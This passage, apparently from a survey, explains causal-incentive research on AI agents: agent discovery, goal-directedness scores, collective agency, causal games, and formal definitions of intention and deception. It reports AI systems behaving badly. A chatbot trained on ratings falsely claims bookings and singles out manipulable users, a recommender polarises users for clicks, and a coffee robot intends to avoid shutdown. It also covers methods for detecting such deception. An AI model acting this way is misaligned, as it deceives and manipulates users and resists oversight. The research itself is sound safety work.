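Mechanised graphs also show the problem with rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from past user data. They include a path that the ordinary diagram leaves out, from users' reactions through the predictor to the recommender's policy.

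From this example, Kenton and colleagues conclude that, in general, an analyst can trust incentive tests on an ordinary diagram only if no mechanism except a decision rule has an arrow from another mechanism. This condition is hard for modern AI systems to meet, because they often contain reward models, user models and other parts trained on data from elsewhere in the system.

An analyst can work out from a diagram alone which mechanisms should affect a decision. To test a variable, the analyst adds a new parent to it in the diagram. If the new parent is d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and its observations, the policy should not respond directly to that variable's mechanism. The analyst can then check the diagram by testing this prediction in an experiment.

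### Thermostats and frozen policies

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat keeps following its old rule and makes a room that is too cold even colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

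By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count a frozen policy as an agent only together with its training process. They find this insight useful because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

Under this definition, however, a frozen policy can skilfully pursue a harmful goal without counting as an agent. As long as its actions have the same effects as in training, it may behave exactly as an agent would. A deployed model may therefore be dangerous even if the definition excludes it.

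Some systems adapt without retraining. People usually change their plans when told that an action has a new effect, and a language model may do the same. Suppose a note in its prompt says that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, and the model stops using the command. If the diagram includes the note as something the model observes, the model's policy hasn't changed, because the policy already specifies what to do for each possible note. If the diagram leaves out the note, the same behaviour looks like a change of policy. The result of applying the definition therefore depends on how the analyst draws the diagram.

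This is part of a wider problem with separating mechanisms from object-level variables. Commenting on an online post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey wrote that the definition works well when the variables already fall neatly into these two categories. Another critic, on the forum LessWrong, objected that the formalism provides no way to separate them. For example, the recommender's model of the user seems to be a mechanism, but it appears among the object-level variables because other variables depend on it.

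The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint that determines how a manufacturer builds a thermometer, which determines whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the diagram | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer and correct readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer and correct readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
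| Blueprint and thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They consider all three results reasonable, since each describes the same design process at a different level of detail. The differences can matter for safety analysis. If a diagram of the original recommender left out clicks, the procedure would label the user's influenced opinions as a utility. The recommender would then seem to value polarisation for its own sake, when polarisation is only a means to get clicks.

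The amount of training required may be the biggest obstacle to using the procedure on a large model. Suppose a system has ten variables, including one decision, and researchers try only two settings of each mechanism. To test every combination of the other nine mechanisms, they need $2^9 = 512$ versions of the environment. If the system adapts only through training, they must retrain it for each version. The experiments that cut variables off from their effects would require still more runs.

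Finding an arrow can take much less work than ruling one out, because a single change in the policy is enough to prove that the arrow exists. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient search methods, though these usually require extra assumptions. They expect automatic discovery to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, such as in software simulations. Their examples are thought experiments, so they don't show how well the procedure would work on a trained network.

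### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

The procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, but some agents pursue their goals more consistently than others. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Following Dennett, they count a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps predict its behaviour.

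To turn a goal into a prediction, they consider every level of utility that an agent could achieve on average. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which adds as few assumptions as possible about how the agent behaves. This gives a set of model policies, $\Pi^{\mathrm{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}$, ranging from very good to very bad at the goal. The score of the actual policy $\pi$ is

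$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi^{\mathrm{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}^D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how well a model policy predicts each decision. The second measures the same for a guess that treats every option as equally likely. The score is the difference between them for the model policy that predicts best.

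In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right, each with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model policies move towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ represents how strongly the mouse pursues the goal. The best prediction comes from $\beta = \log 2$, which makes this probability 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$. A random guess has a log-probability of $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so the score is 0.19. The same formula gives these scores for other mice:

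| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always gets it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give a negative score to a policy that does worse than chance.

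The scores don't change if we double the utility of the cheese, because halving $\beta$ gives the same model policy. A score is always zero for a goal that the agent can't affect. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options, since a larger problem offers more opportunities to tell purposeful behaviour from chance. This makes scores from problems of different sizes hard to compare.

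If researchers don't know the goal, they can choose target variables and search for the utility function of those variables that gives the highest score. For example, they could test whether a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences without having to specify the direction of that influence.

This search can also detect some instrumental goals. Suppose tomorrow's state d-separates an agent's decisions from next week's outcome, meaning that it blocks every path between them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent's score for tomorrow's state is then at least as high as its score for next week's outcome. In such cases, researchers can find evidence of a long-term goal without looking far into the future.

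They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares along the top row. It gets 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. When it moves, wind has a 30% chance of carrying it one square further up than it intended.

In the first experiment, the agent followed a good policy but acted at random between 10% and 90% of the time. As its behaviour became more random, its score fell towards zero, whether measured against the true reward or against the best utility function a small neural network could find.

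In the second experiment, the agent always behaved optimally, but the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as though it wanted only those. Someone using the measure to discover an unknown goal could therefore find one narrower than the goal the agent was trained on.

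The score also depends on which target variables researchers choose. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score when the target variables are its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. A low score may mean only that researchers didn't measure the variable the system optimizes.

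The score also reflects only behaviour in situations that actually arise. A rock that is the best possible size for blocking a pipe would get the highest possible score for that goal, even though it would not adapt to a wider pipe. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help to distinguish real goals from accidental ones, but leave this to future work. Their method already requires researchers to run different policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

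*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), by Rajcic and Søgaard, makes a more basic criticism. It takes up the mouse example and argues that the conceptual ambiguities in attributing goals are hard to resolve. It proposes that a workable measure of goal-directedness would have to draw on simulations of social practices.

### When a group counts as one agent

The actor-critic example did not explain why an analyst may treat two agents as one. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain this using causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple model accurately summarises a more detailed one. They are concerned that several AI systems might form a collective agent with capabilities and goals that none of them has alone.

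To compare the two models, the analyst needs a rule $\tau$ for summarising the detailed variables $\mathbf{V}$, and a rule $\omega$ for translating interventions. For each intervention $\tilde y$ on the detailed mechanisms that $\omega$ covers, the summary must match what the simple model predicts:

$$P(\tau(\mathbf{V}) \mid do(\tilde y)) = P^*(\mathbf{V}^* \mid do(\omega(\tilde y)))$$

Here $\mathbf{V}^*$ and $P^*$ are the variables and probabilities of the simple model. If the detailed model has several possible equilibria, the simple model must have matching ones. A group counts as a collective agent if a simple model that meets this condition represents it as a single agent.

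Anything can be described as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because every action is equally good for such an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour changes in response to some change in the other mechanisms. This condition resembles Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent.

They prove that treating the actor and critic as one agent is valid. The critic learns the expected reward of each action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. A single reward-maximising agent would choose the same action, regardless of how actions affect the state and how the state affects the reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the simpler diagram without explaining why it was justified.

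Two agents that share a goal can't always be treated as one agent. In another example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, receives 1 if both choose 0, and receives nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if two separate agents each expect the other to choose 0, neither can do better by switching to 1, so they may both keep choosing 0.

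By this standard, the pair is not a collective agent. It would be one if each agent chose as though the other would adapt to its choice. Kenton and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, groups together any decisions with the same utility.

Jørgensen and colleagues also give a condition that rules out non-trivial collective agency. If none of the group's mechanisms ever responds to a change elsewhere, and the simple model preserves everything the group observes, the group is at most a trivial agent.

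The second part of this condition is needed because a summary can make behaviour look adaptive when it isn't. Suppose a person always takes an umbrella in the rain but never in the snow. If the summary records only "bad weather", and the climate shifts from rain to snow, the person will seem to have changed their behaviour in bad weather, although they are following the same rule.

The result would apply to a group of frozen AI systems that never change their policies. Like a single frozen policy, the group could still cause harm by continuing to do what it learned in training.

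To see whether groups can be partly agent-like, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. A citizen's utility was

$$aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$$

where $q$ is their own country's pollution, $Q$ is the world total, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary between citizens. The researchers changed how much citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network then learned to translate these changes into preferences for each country as a whole, so that a model with five agents could predict the results of the votes.

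They compared three voting systems. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments encourage citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level of pollution with the highest total utility. The others used the median vote or let a randomly chosen citizen decide. The table compares the model's average error with that of a simple baseline, which predicted that the changes in preferences would have no effect:

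| Voting system | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result is unsurprising, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form as the one assumed for each country. The median vote is a better test, since it was not guaranteed to make a country behave like a single agent. When a random citizen decides, the same change in preferences can lead to very different outcomes, which makes it hard to learn a useful translation.

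The simulation used simple preferences and tested the model on changes drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and suggest trying the framework next on groups of trained reinforcement learning agents and language models. They note that others have already tried to measure the goal-directedness of individual agents of both kinds.

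Groups of trained agents may not fit the theory exactly. They may be only approximately rational, which the framework can allow for with a weaker definition of rationality. But the framework describes only the policies that agents eventually settle on, and agents that learn at the same time may never settle. Some multi-agent training algorithms cycle endlessly, with each agent changing its strategy in response to the others.

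## Analysing several agents, their intentions and deception

When several agents share an environment, the best policy for one can depend on the policies of the others. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch created the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) for such cases, with separate decision and utility nodes for each agent. The arrows in a MAID need not represent causes, so it can be used to make predictions but not to answer questions about interventions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) requires the arrows to be causal and calls the result a causal game. A structural causal game also has exact functions, like a SCIM, so it can be used to answer counterfactual questions.

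The main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree, but not whether they work hard, and decides whether to offer a job. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

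This game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers | All graduates, and 80% of the rest | 4 |
| Everyone | All graduates, and at most 60% of anyone else | 3.5 |

A question about a causal game can therefore have several answers, one for each equilibrium. An analyst can list them all, give a range, or ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium.

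### Whose rule depends on whose

To solve a game, it helps to know which agents need to take account of which others. Koller and Milch's test for this has the same form as the earlier test for which mechanisms affect a decision. To see whether the firm's hiring rule depends on the worker's rule, the analyst adds a new parent to the worker's decision and looks for an open path from that parent to the firm's utility, given the firm's decision and what the firm observes.

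In the job market there is such a path. The worker's decision is a collider between the new parent and the worker's temperament. The firm observes that decision, which opens the path from the new parent to temperament and on to the firm's utility. The firm therefore can't infer temperament from a degree unless it knows which workers go to university. The worker's rule also depends on the firm's, because a degree is only worth getting if it helps the worker get a job, so the two rules have to be worked out together.

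If the job instead requires skills that people learn at university, the firm cares about the degree and not about temperament, so the path disappears. The firm can choose the best response to each applicant without knowing why some of them studied, and the worker can then respond to the firm's rule.

A subgame is a part of a game that can be solved separately in this way. Traditional game theory finds subgames in a game tree, which has a branch for every possible sequence of events. In the tree for the revised job market, the firm's decision does not form a subgame, because the firm can't tell whether it is on the hard-working or the lazy branch. The diagram shows that this ignorance makes no difference. Hammond and colleagues generalise Koller and Milch's test from decision rules to all the rules of a game, using the mechanised graphs that Kenton and colleagues use to discover agents. They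 prove that every subgame in the tree has a counterpart in the diagram, and that the diagram may have additional subgames.

Subgames also help to rule out implausible equilibria. In another example, a delivery robot moves around a warehouse quickly or slowly, and may break things if it moves quickly. A cleaning robot sees this and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling lets it repair any damage but costs energy and may obstruct the delivery robot. Their average payoffs are:

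| | Cleaner patrols | Cleaner stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot moves quickly | Delivery 2, cleaner 5 | Delivery 4, cleaner 4 |
| Delivery robot moves slowly | Delivery 1, cleaner 5 | Delivery 2, cleaner 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the delivery robot moves quickly and the cleaner would patrol whatever the delivery robot did. Patrolling in response to a slow move is an empty threat, because the cleaner would do better to stay put. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring every agent to play a best response in every subgame. The cleaner then patrols only if the delivery robot moves quickly, and the delivery robot gets 2 at either speed. If the cleaner has any chance of making a mistake, however small, the delivery robot should move quickly, because a mistake would then raise the delivery robot's payoff to 4, while a mistake after a slow move would cut it to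 1.

Some games have no equilibrium of the kind these diagrams describe, in which each agent randomises separately at each decision. This can happen if an agent forgets too much of what it knew or did. Hammond and colleagues note that such an equilibrium always exists if no agent's decision rules depend on each other in a loop.

### Interventions that agents know about

In a game, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention "pre-policy" if the agents know about it. They can then adapt, so the analyst has to solve the game again. If the intervention is "post-policy", the agents don't know about it, and the analyst works out what follows from their old policies. The terms describe what the agents know rather than when something happens in the game.

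They illustrate the difference with two changes to the job market. If someone forces every worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the worker's average payoff ranges from −1.5 to 3.5 (the paper lists only these two endpoints), depending on how the firm was treating graduates. If a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows about it, the average is 4.25.

Applying the same lottery in both ways isolates the effect of the firm's knowledge:

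| Equilibrium before the lottery | Worker's average if the firm doesn't know | Worker's average if the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes to university | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Half of the hard workers go | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Everyone goes | 1.75 to 3.25 | 4.25 |

Suppose everyone used to go to university and the firm rejected anyone without a degree. Under a secret lottery, the half who win get the job and average 3.5 after the cost of studying, while the other half get nothing, so the overall average is 1.75. If the firm knows about the lottery, it realises that a degree no longer indicates temperament. It gains 0.5 on average by hiring someone at random and loses 0.5 by rejecting them, so it hires everyone. Workers then get 5, minus the average cost of university.

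Observing a choice also differs from forcing it. In the equilibrium where half of the hard workers study, a worker who is seen to go to university must be hard-working and gets 4. A worker who is secretly forced to go may be lazy, and averages 3.5. A counterfactual question gives a third answer. Someone who chose not to go is lazy with probability 2/3, so if they had gone they would have averaged about 3.33. (Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer to this last question, but this seems to be a slip, because it ignores what the worker's choice reveals.)

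The case study uses published figures on home insurance in the UK, where insurers attracted new customers with low prices and charged them more on renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, proposed to ban this. It expected renewing customers to pay less and customers overall to be better off. Insurers would know about the ban before they set prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention.

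The model has two insurers and customers who value a policy at £296. Providing a policy costs an insurer £206. Switching costs most customers £38, but 28% never switch. Before the ban, both insurers charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. After it, one charges everyone £288 and the other £250, because they make more from customers who won't leave than they would by competing for the rest. The average customer's net benefit falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, the price settles at £224 and the benefit rises to £72.

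The model has only two insurers and one round of pricing, so it doesn't show that the real ban was a mistake. The distinction still matters, because an analyst who assumed that insurers would keep their old pricing rules would miss the effect that reverses the regulator's prediction.

The incentive tests in the rest of the framework still apply to one agent at a time. Hammond and colleagues hoped that causal games would provide a basis for extending them, but left that to future work.

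### Steering a group through one agent

An engineer can also choose an intervention to move a group of agents from one equilibrium to a better one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to do this by guiding a single agent. Their motivating example is a busy junction where nobody can instruct every self-driving car at once, but telling one car to give way might be enough to coordinate the others.

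Liu and colleagues use MAIDs to compare three arrangements. If agents receive no outside guidance, their decision rules depend on each other in a loop, and agents that learn separately may settle on incompatible rules. A central coordinator that signals to every agent can break the loop, but this is often impractical. In the diagrams Liu and colleagues analyse, guiding only one agent also breaks the loop, because that agent's rule no longer depends on the others' rules and the other agents adapt to it.

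Liu and colleagues' method adds a new parent to the chosen agent's decision. A trained module sets this parent's value from the agent's observations and a signal that represents an additional goal. Training maximises the sum of the group's shared utility and the utility of the additional goal. This is meant to select, from the equilibria that are equally good for the shared task, one that also meets the additional goal. Liu and colleagues report that the method worked in simple simulated worlds and in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

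This turns the graph test for dependence between agents into a tool for deciding how to train them. But anyone who controls the guided agent can influence the whole group, which is a safety concern the diagrams can help describe.

### What an agent intends

The diagrams so far show what agents have reason to do. To say that one agent deceives another, we also need to know why it acted. For example, if Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, he foresees the loss of the car but doesn't intend it.

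*The Reasons that Agents Act*, a 2024 paper by Francis Rhys Ward and others, gives a test for intention. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose Bob starts a fire that destroys a car and gets him money. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

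Two complications make the full definition longer. The first is that an agent can have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough alone. Suppose donating to charity costs Alice 3 and brings three benefits worth 2 each: it helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her tax. Donating is then worth 3 overall. If she were guaranteed one of the benefits anyway, not donating would be worth only 2, so she would still donate. If she were guaranteed any two, not donating would be worth 4, so she would keep her money. Each benefit belongs to a pair whose guarantee would change her decision, so she intends all three. Donating also signs her up to a newsletter, but whichever benefits were guaranteed, guaranteeing the newsletter as well wouldn't change her decision, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

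The other complication is chance. Suppose a spy sends signals to enemy submarines to direct them into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to enter the minefield anyway, the spy wanted this outcome but did not intentionally cause it.

The formal definition compares the agent's actual policy, $\pi$, with an alternative, $\hat\pi$. It asks for a set of variables, $\mathbf{Y}$, and a set of situations for each of them, collectively $W$, such that

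$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}]$$

The left-hand side is the agent's expected utility under its actual policy. The right-hand side is its expected utility under the alternative, if the variables in $\mathbf{Y}$ still took the values that the actual policy would have given them in the chosen situations. Both sets must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects such as the newsletter and lucky accidents such as the submarine. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes that remain.

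The expectations in this formula come from the agent's own model of the world. In an example from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't know who the pedestrian was. In his model, hitting the pedestrian would not kill his uncle, so he didn't kill him intentionally.

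### Earlier definitions and instrumental control

This definition adapts one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who also used structural causal models. They distinguished between intending to influence a variable and intending to bring about a particular value of it. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends to bring about a value in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense if it intends to influence the variable, the value is possible under its policy, and no other possible value would be better for the agent.

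The last condition can misidentify what an agent intends. Suppose a video recommender shows addictive content to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender an even higher reward, but nothing it shows can make the user fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to keep watching only in cases where the user is asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. Under the newer definition, it intends this only in cases where its choice of content makes the user keep watching. In general, the newer definition guarantees that an agent intends only outcomes that it believes its decision causes.

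Intention is also closely related to the instrumental control incentive, and both have the same graph test. If a variable lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node, then in some model with that graph the agent intentionally causes an outcome of that variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* concludes that its definition captures instrumental goals. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, operate the machine and avoid being switched off, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed.

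The two concepts can still lead to different conclusions about the same model. In the lecture example, attendance has an instrumental control incentive, but the lecturer doesn't intend to lower it. If attendance were going to fall anyway, the lecturer would still put the lecture online, because the average mark would be 72 online and 62 offline.

The illustrative recommender is a harder case. It would still choose the polarising post even if users were going to become just as extreme after the neutral one, because the polarising post would get 0.66 clicks and the neutral post 0.38. On a direct reading of the definition, the recommender doesn't intend to make users extreme, although it benefits from doing so.

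Whether manipulation counts as intended may change if polarising users is modelled as a separate step. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the program first showed users posts they rarely clicked on, which made them more responsive later. If the users' later interests had been guaranteed anyway, the program would have gained nothing by giving up those early clicks, so this manipulation would presumably count as intended. An analyst who draws a whole campaign of posts as a single choice between two options could therefore miss an intention that a more detailed model would reveal.

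### What counts as deception

In 2023, Ward and others applied these ideas to deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. According to the Causal Incentives website, the paper gives a formal definition of deception and a graph test for it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) turns this kind of definition into a check that a computer can run on a causal game. Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about a statement $\phi$ if four conditions hold together in at least one situation.

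Suppose a seller wants someone to buy a used car, and $\phi$ is "the engine is sound". Each condition excludes a different case:

| Condition | A case it excludes |
|---|---|
| $S$ intends to cause $T$'s decision | A mechanic leaves out an old report, and a passing customer misreads it and buys the car |
| $T$ believes $\phi$ | The buyer sees through the lie but wants the car for parts |
| $S$ does not believe $\phi$ | The seller honestly thinks the engine is sound |
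| $\phi$ is false | The seller invents a story about the engine, which happens to be in good condition |

None of the conditions requires $S$ to say anything false. The seller could deceive the buyer by warming up the engine before a test drive so that it starts easily. The seller also doesn't have to believe that the engine is faulty, because a seller who doesn't know whether it is, and praises it anyway, meets the third condition.

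As written, the check doesn't require $S$ to have caused the false belief. Suppose the buyer already thinks the engine is sound because of a glowing magazine review. The seller knows it isn't, says nothing and closes the sale by offering a discount. All four conditions hold, so the check can't distinguish this from an outright lie, though some people would call it deception by omission and others hard bargaining.

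Other researchers define deception more loosely. Park, Goldstein and colleagues define it in *AI Deception* (2023) as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same main title draws on studies of animal signalling and counts a system as deceptive if it induces false beliefs for its own benefit. Neither summary definition mentions what the deceiver believes. A chatbot that learned to repeat a popular falsehood because users rewarded it for doing so, and that itself acted as if the falsehood were true, could count as deceptive under these definitions but not under the four conditions.

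The 2025 survey concludes that researchers have now demonstrated deception in language models and AI agents, but a result that meets its definition may not meet the stricter one. For example, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on user ratings, and it learned to claim that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed. The claim was false, and the tool's error was in the model's context. To show intention as well, researchers would need to check whether the model would stop making the claim if it were sure of a good rating anyway.

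*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* compares two ways to prevent deception in small games. A path-specific objective removes the reward for influencing the other agent. Shielding uses the deception check to steer the agent away from deceptive policies. In one game, the best policy without any safeguard was deceptive, and both methods led the agent to the best honest policy. In a second game, the agent could gain only by influencing the other agent. Shielding still produced the best honest policy, but the agent with the path-specific objective learned nothing useful.

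This supports the earlier concern that a path-specific objective would stop a chatbot from being rewarded for telling people something true. Shielding preserves honest influence, but it requires much more knowledge. The check has to compute what both agents believe and intend in every situation of a fully specified game. This is possible in a small game but not for a chatbot talking to real people.

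### Can behaviour reveal beliefs and intentions?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a version of intention that depends only on behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have the same effect, the system intended the outcome. The test works without knowledge of the system's goal. This definition addresses the objection that nobody can see what an AI system believes or intends, and that its behaviour fits many explanations. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has warned against applying words like "believes" and "intends" to language models at all.

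This has to be a pre-policy intervention, because a system that doesn't know the outcome is guaranteed has no reason to act differently, whatever it intends.

One example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed it in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, which suggests it intended to get the coin.

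The paper also applies the test to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in a few sample conversations. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered the question about aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance to the user.

In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but continued if the user mentioned an apple instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" as a step towards its goal.

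A final conversation shows how the test can fail. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, it refused because the extra sentence named the explosive in plain English and made the request look dangerous. In a conversation, researchers can guarantee an outcome only by telling the model about it, and the model may react to the message for other reasons.

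*The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition under two conditions. The agent must choose optimally after every possible intervention, and it must prefer one policy to another only if the preferred policy gives it strictly more utility. The paper argues that GPT-4 approximately meets the first condition because it adapts to many kinds of prompt. A few conversations are weak support for this claim, and the explosives example is evidence against it. The test also assumes that the researchers and the agent share the same model of the world. An observer who knew that the pedestrian was Louis's uncle, and assumed that Louis knew it too, would misjudge what Louis intended.

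Belief raises a similar problem. Under a behavioural test, the car buyer could be said to believe that the engine is sound if they act as they would if they had seen that it was sound, and would act differently if they had seen that it was faulty. The test can't determine what a buyer believes if they would take the car in either case. It also treats a belief as whatever observation would explain the decision, which fits poorly if the agent forgets or misremembers what it has seen.

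Benthall and Lujan's structural causal decision processes can represent such agents. They don't assume that an agent forms its beliefs rationally, so an analyst can include how it forms its memories in the diagram. The analyst can also limit which decisions are available and leave some inputs open. This could help to distinguish a buyer whom the seller misled from one who misremembered a report. So far, however, the models contain only one agent, so they can't represent deception, which involves two.

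More data on ordinary behaviour may not settle these questions. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) studies systems such as markets and power grids, whose parts keep reacting to one another until they reach an equilibrium. Its graphs can contain feedback loops between variables, unlike the object-level graph of a causal game. An analyst can set a variable, change a player's payoffs, add or remove players, or change which equilibrium the system selects, and then use the model to find the new equilibrium.

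They prove that passive observation can leave the causes completely undetermined. In one class of stable linear systems, equilibrium data reveal none of the interactions between variables if researchers know neither which variables affect each other nor how their sensors combine them. Under further conditions, experiments that target individual variables can recover these interactions, but researchers generally have to intervene on every variable. They can leave one out only if it directly affects all the others.

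These theorems support the part of the objection that watching agents that have already adapted to each other may not reveal why they behave as they do, though the theorems are not about belief or intention. The behavioural definition avoids this problem only when researchers can make the right interventions. Even then, it identifies only the outcomes that a system's choices depend on. *The Reasons that Agents Act* explicitly separates this from intention as a mental state, so a system could meet the definition without having anything like a human purpose.

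## Testing whether a trained agent behaves as its diagram predicts

The behavioural test for intention works only if the agent chooses optimally and shares the researchers' model of the world. The incentive theorems rest on similar assumptions, because they describe optimal policies in a diagram an analyst has drawn. A trained recommender could depart from its diagram in several ways. It might never discover that polarising posts earn more clicks. It might have learned to pursue something that correlated with clicks in training, such as long comment threads. Or it might choose the best posts according to a mistaken model of how posts affect opinions.

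A policy that falls only modestly short of the best one can still behave differently from it. This shortfall in expected utility is called regret. In the illustrative recommender, the polarising post gets 0.66 clicks and the neutral post 0.48, so always showing the neutral post has a regret of 0.18. If all we know about a trained recommender is that its regret is at most 0.2, it could be showing either post.

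### Reward and the goal a model learns

A more basic objection is that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal. During training, reward makes the behaviour that led to it more likely, and a model can acquire that behaviour without representing reward at all. In that case, the utility node describes what training selects for, but the trained model may have a different goal or none.

A partial answer is that the framework's theorems don't require the model to want anything. They describe what the highest-scoring policies have in common, and successful training finds high-scoring policies whatever goes on inside them. For example, the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to single out users who were open to manipulation. Analyzing the reward would have been enough to predict this, without assuming that the chatbots wanted good ratings.

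The reply is weaker when conditions differ from those in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* puts this part of the objection in the framework's terms by calling a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation that training covers. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, CoinRun is ambiguous between getting the coin and reaching the end of the level.

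The paper proves that a training method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The proof assumes that the method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training, and that the right and wrong goals call for very different behaviour elsewhere. An agent that is optimal for the wrong goal everywhere is also optimal for the right goal in training, so the method might produce it.

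An analyst would first have to find out what goal the agent had learned, but could then redraw the diagram with that goal as the utility. The incentive theorems would apply to the agent if it pursued that goal optimally.

### Recovering a causal graph from an agent's decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024) give a stronger answer to the worry that an agent has a mistaken picture of the world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they prove that an agent can adapt to a wide enough range of changes only if it has learned the causal relationships in its environment.

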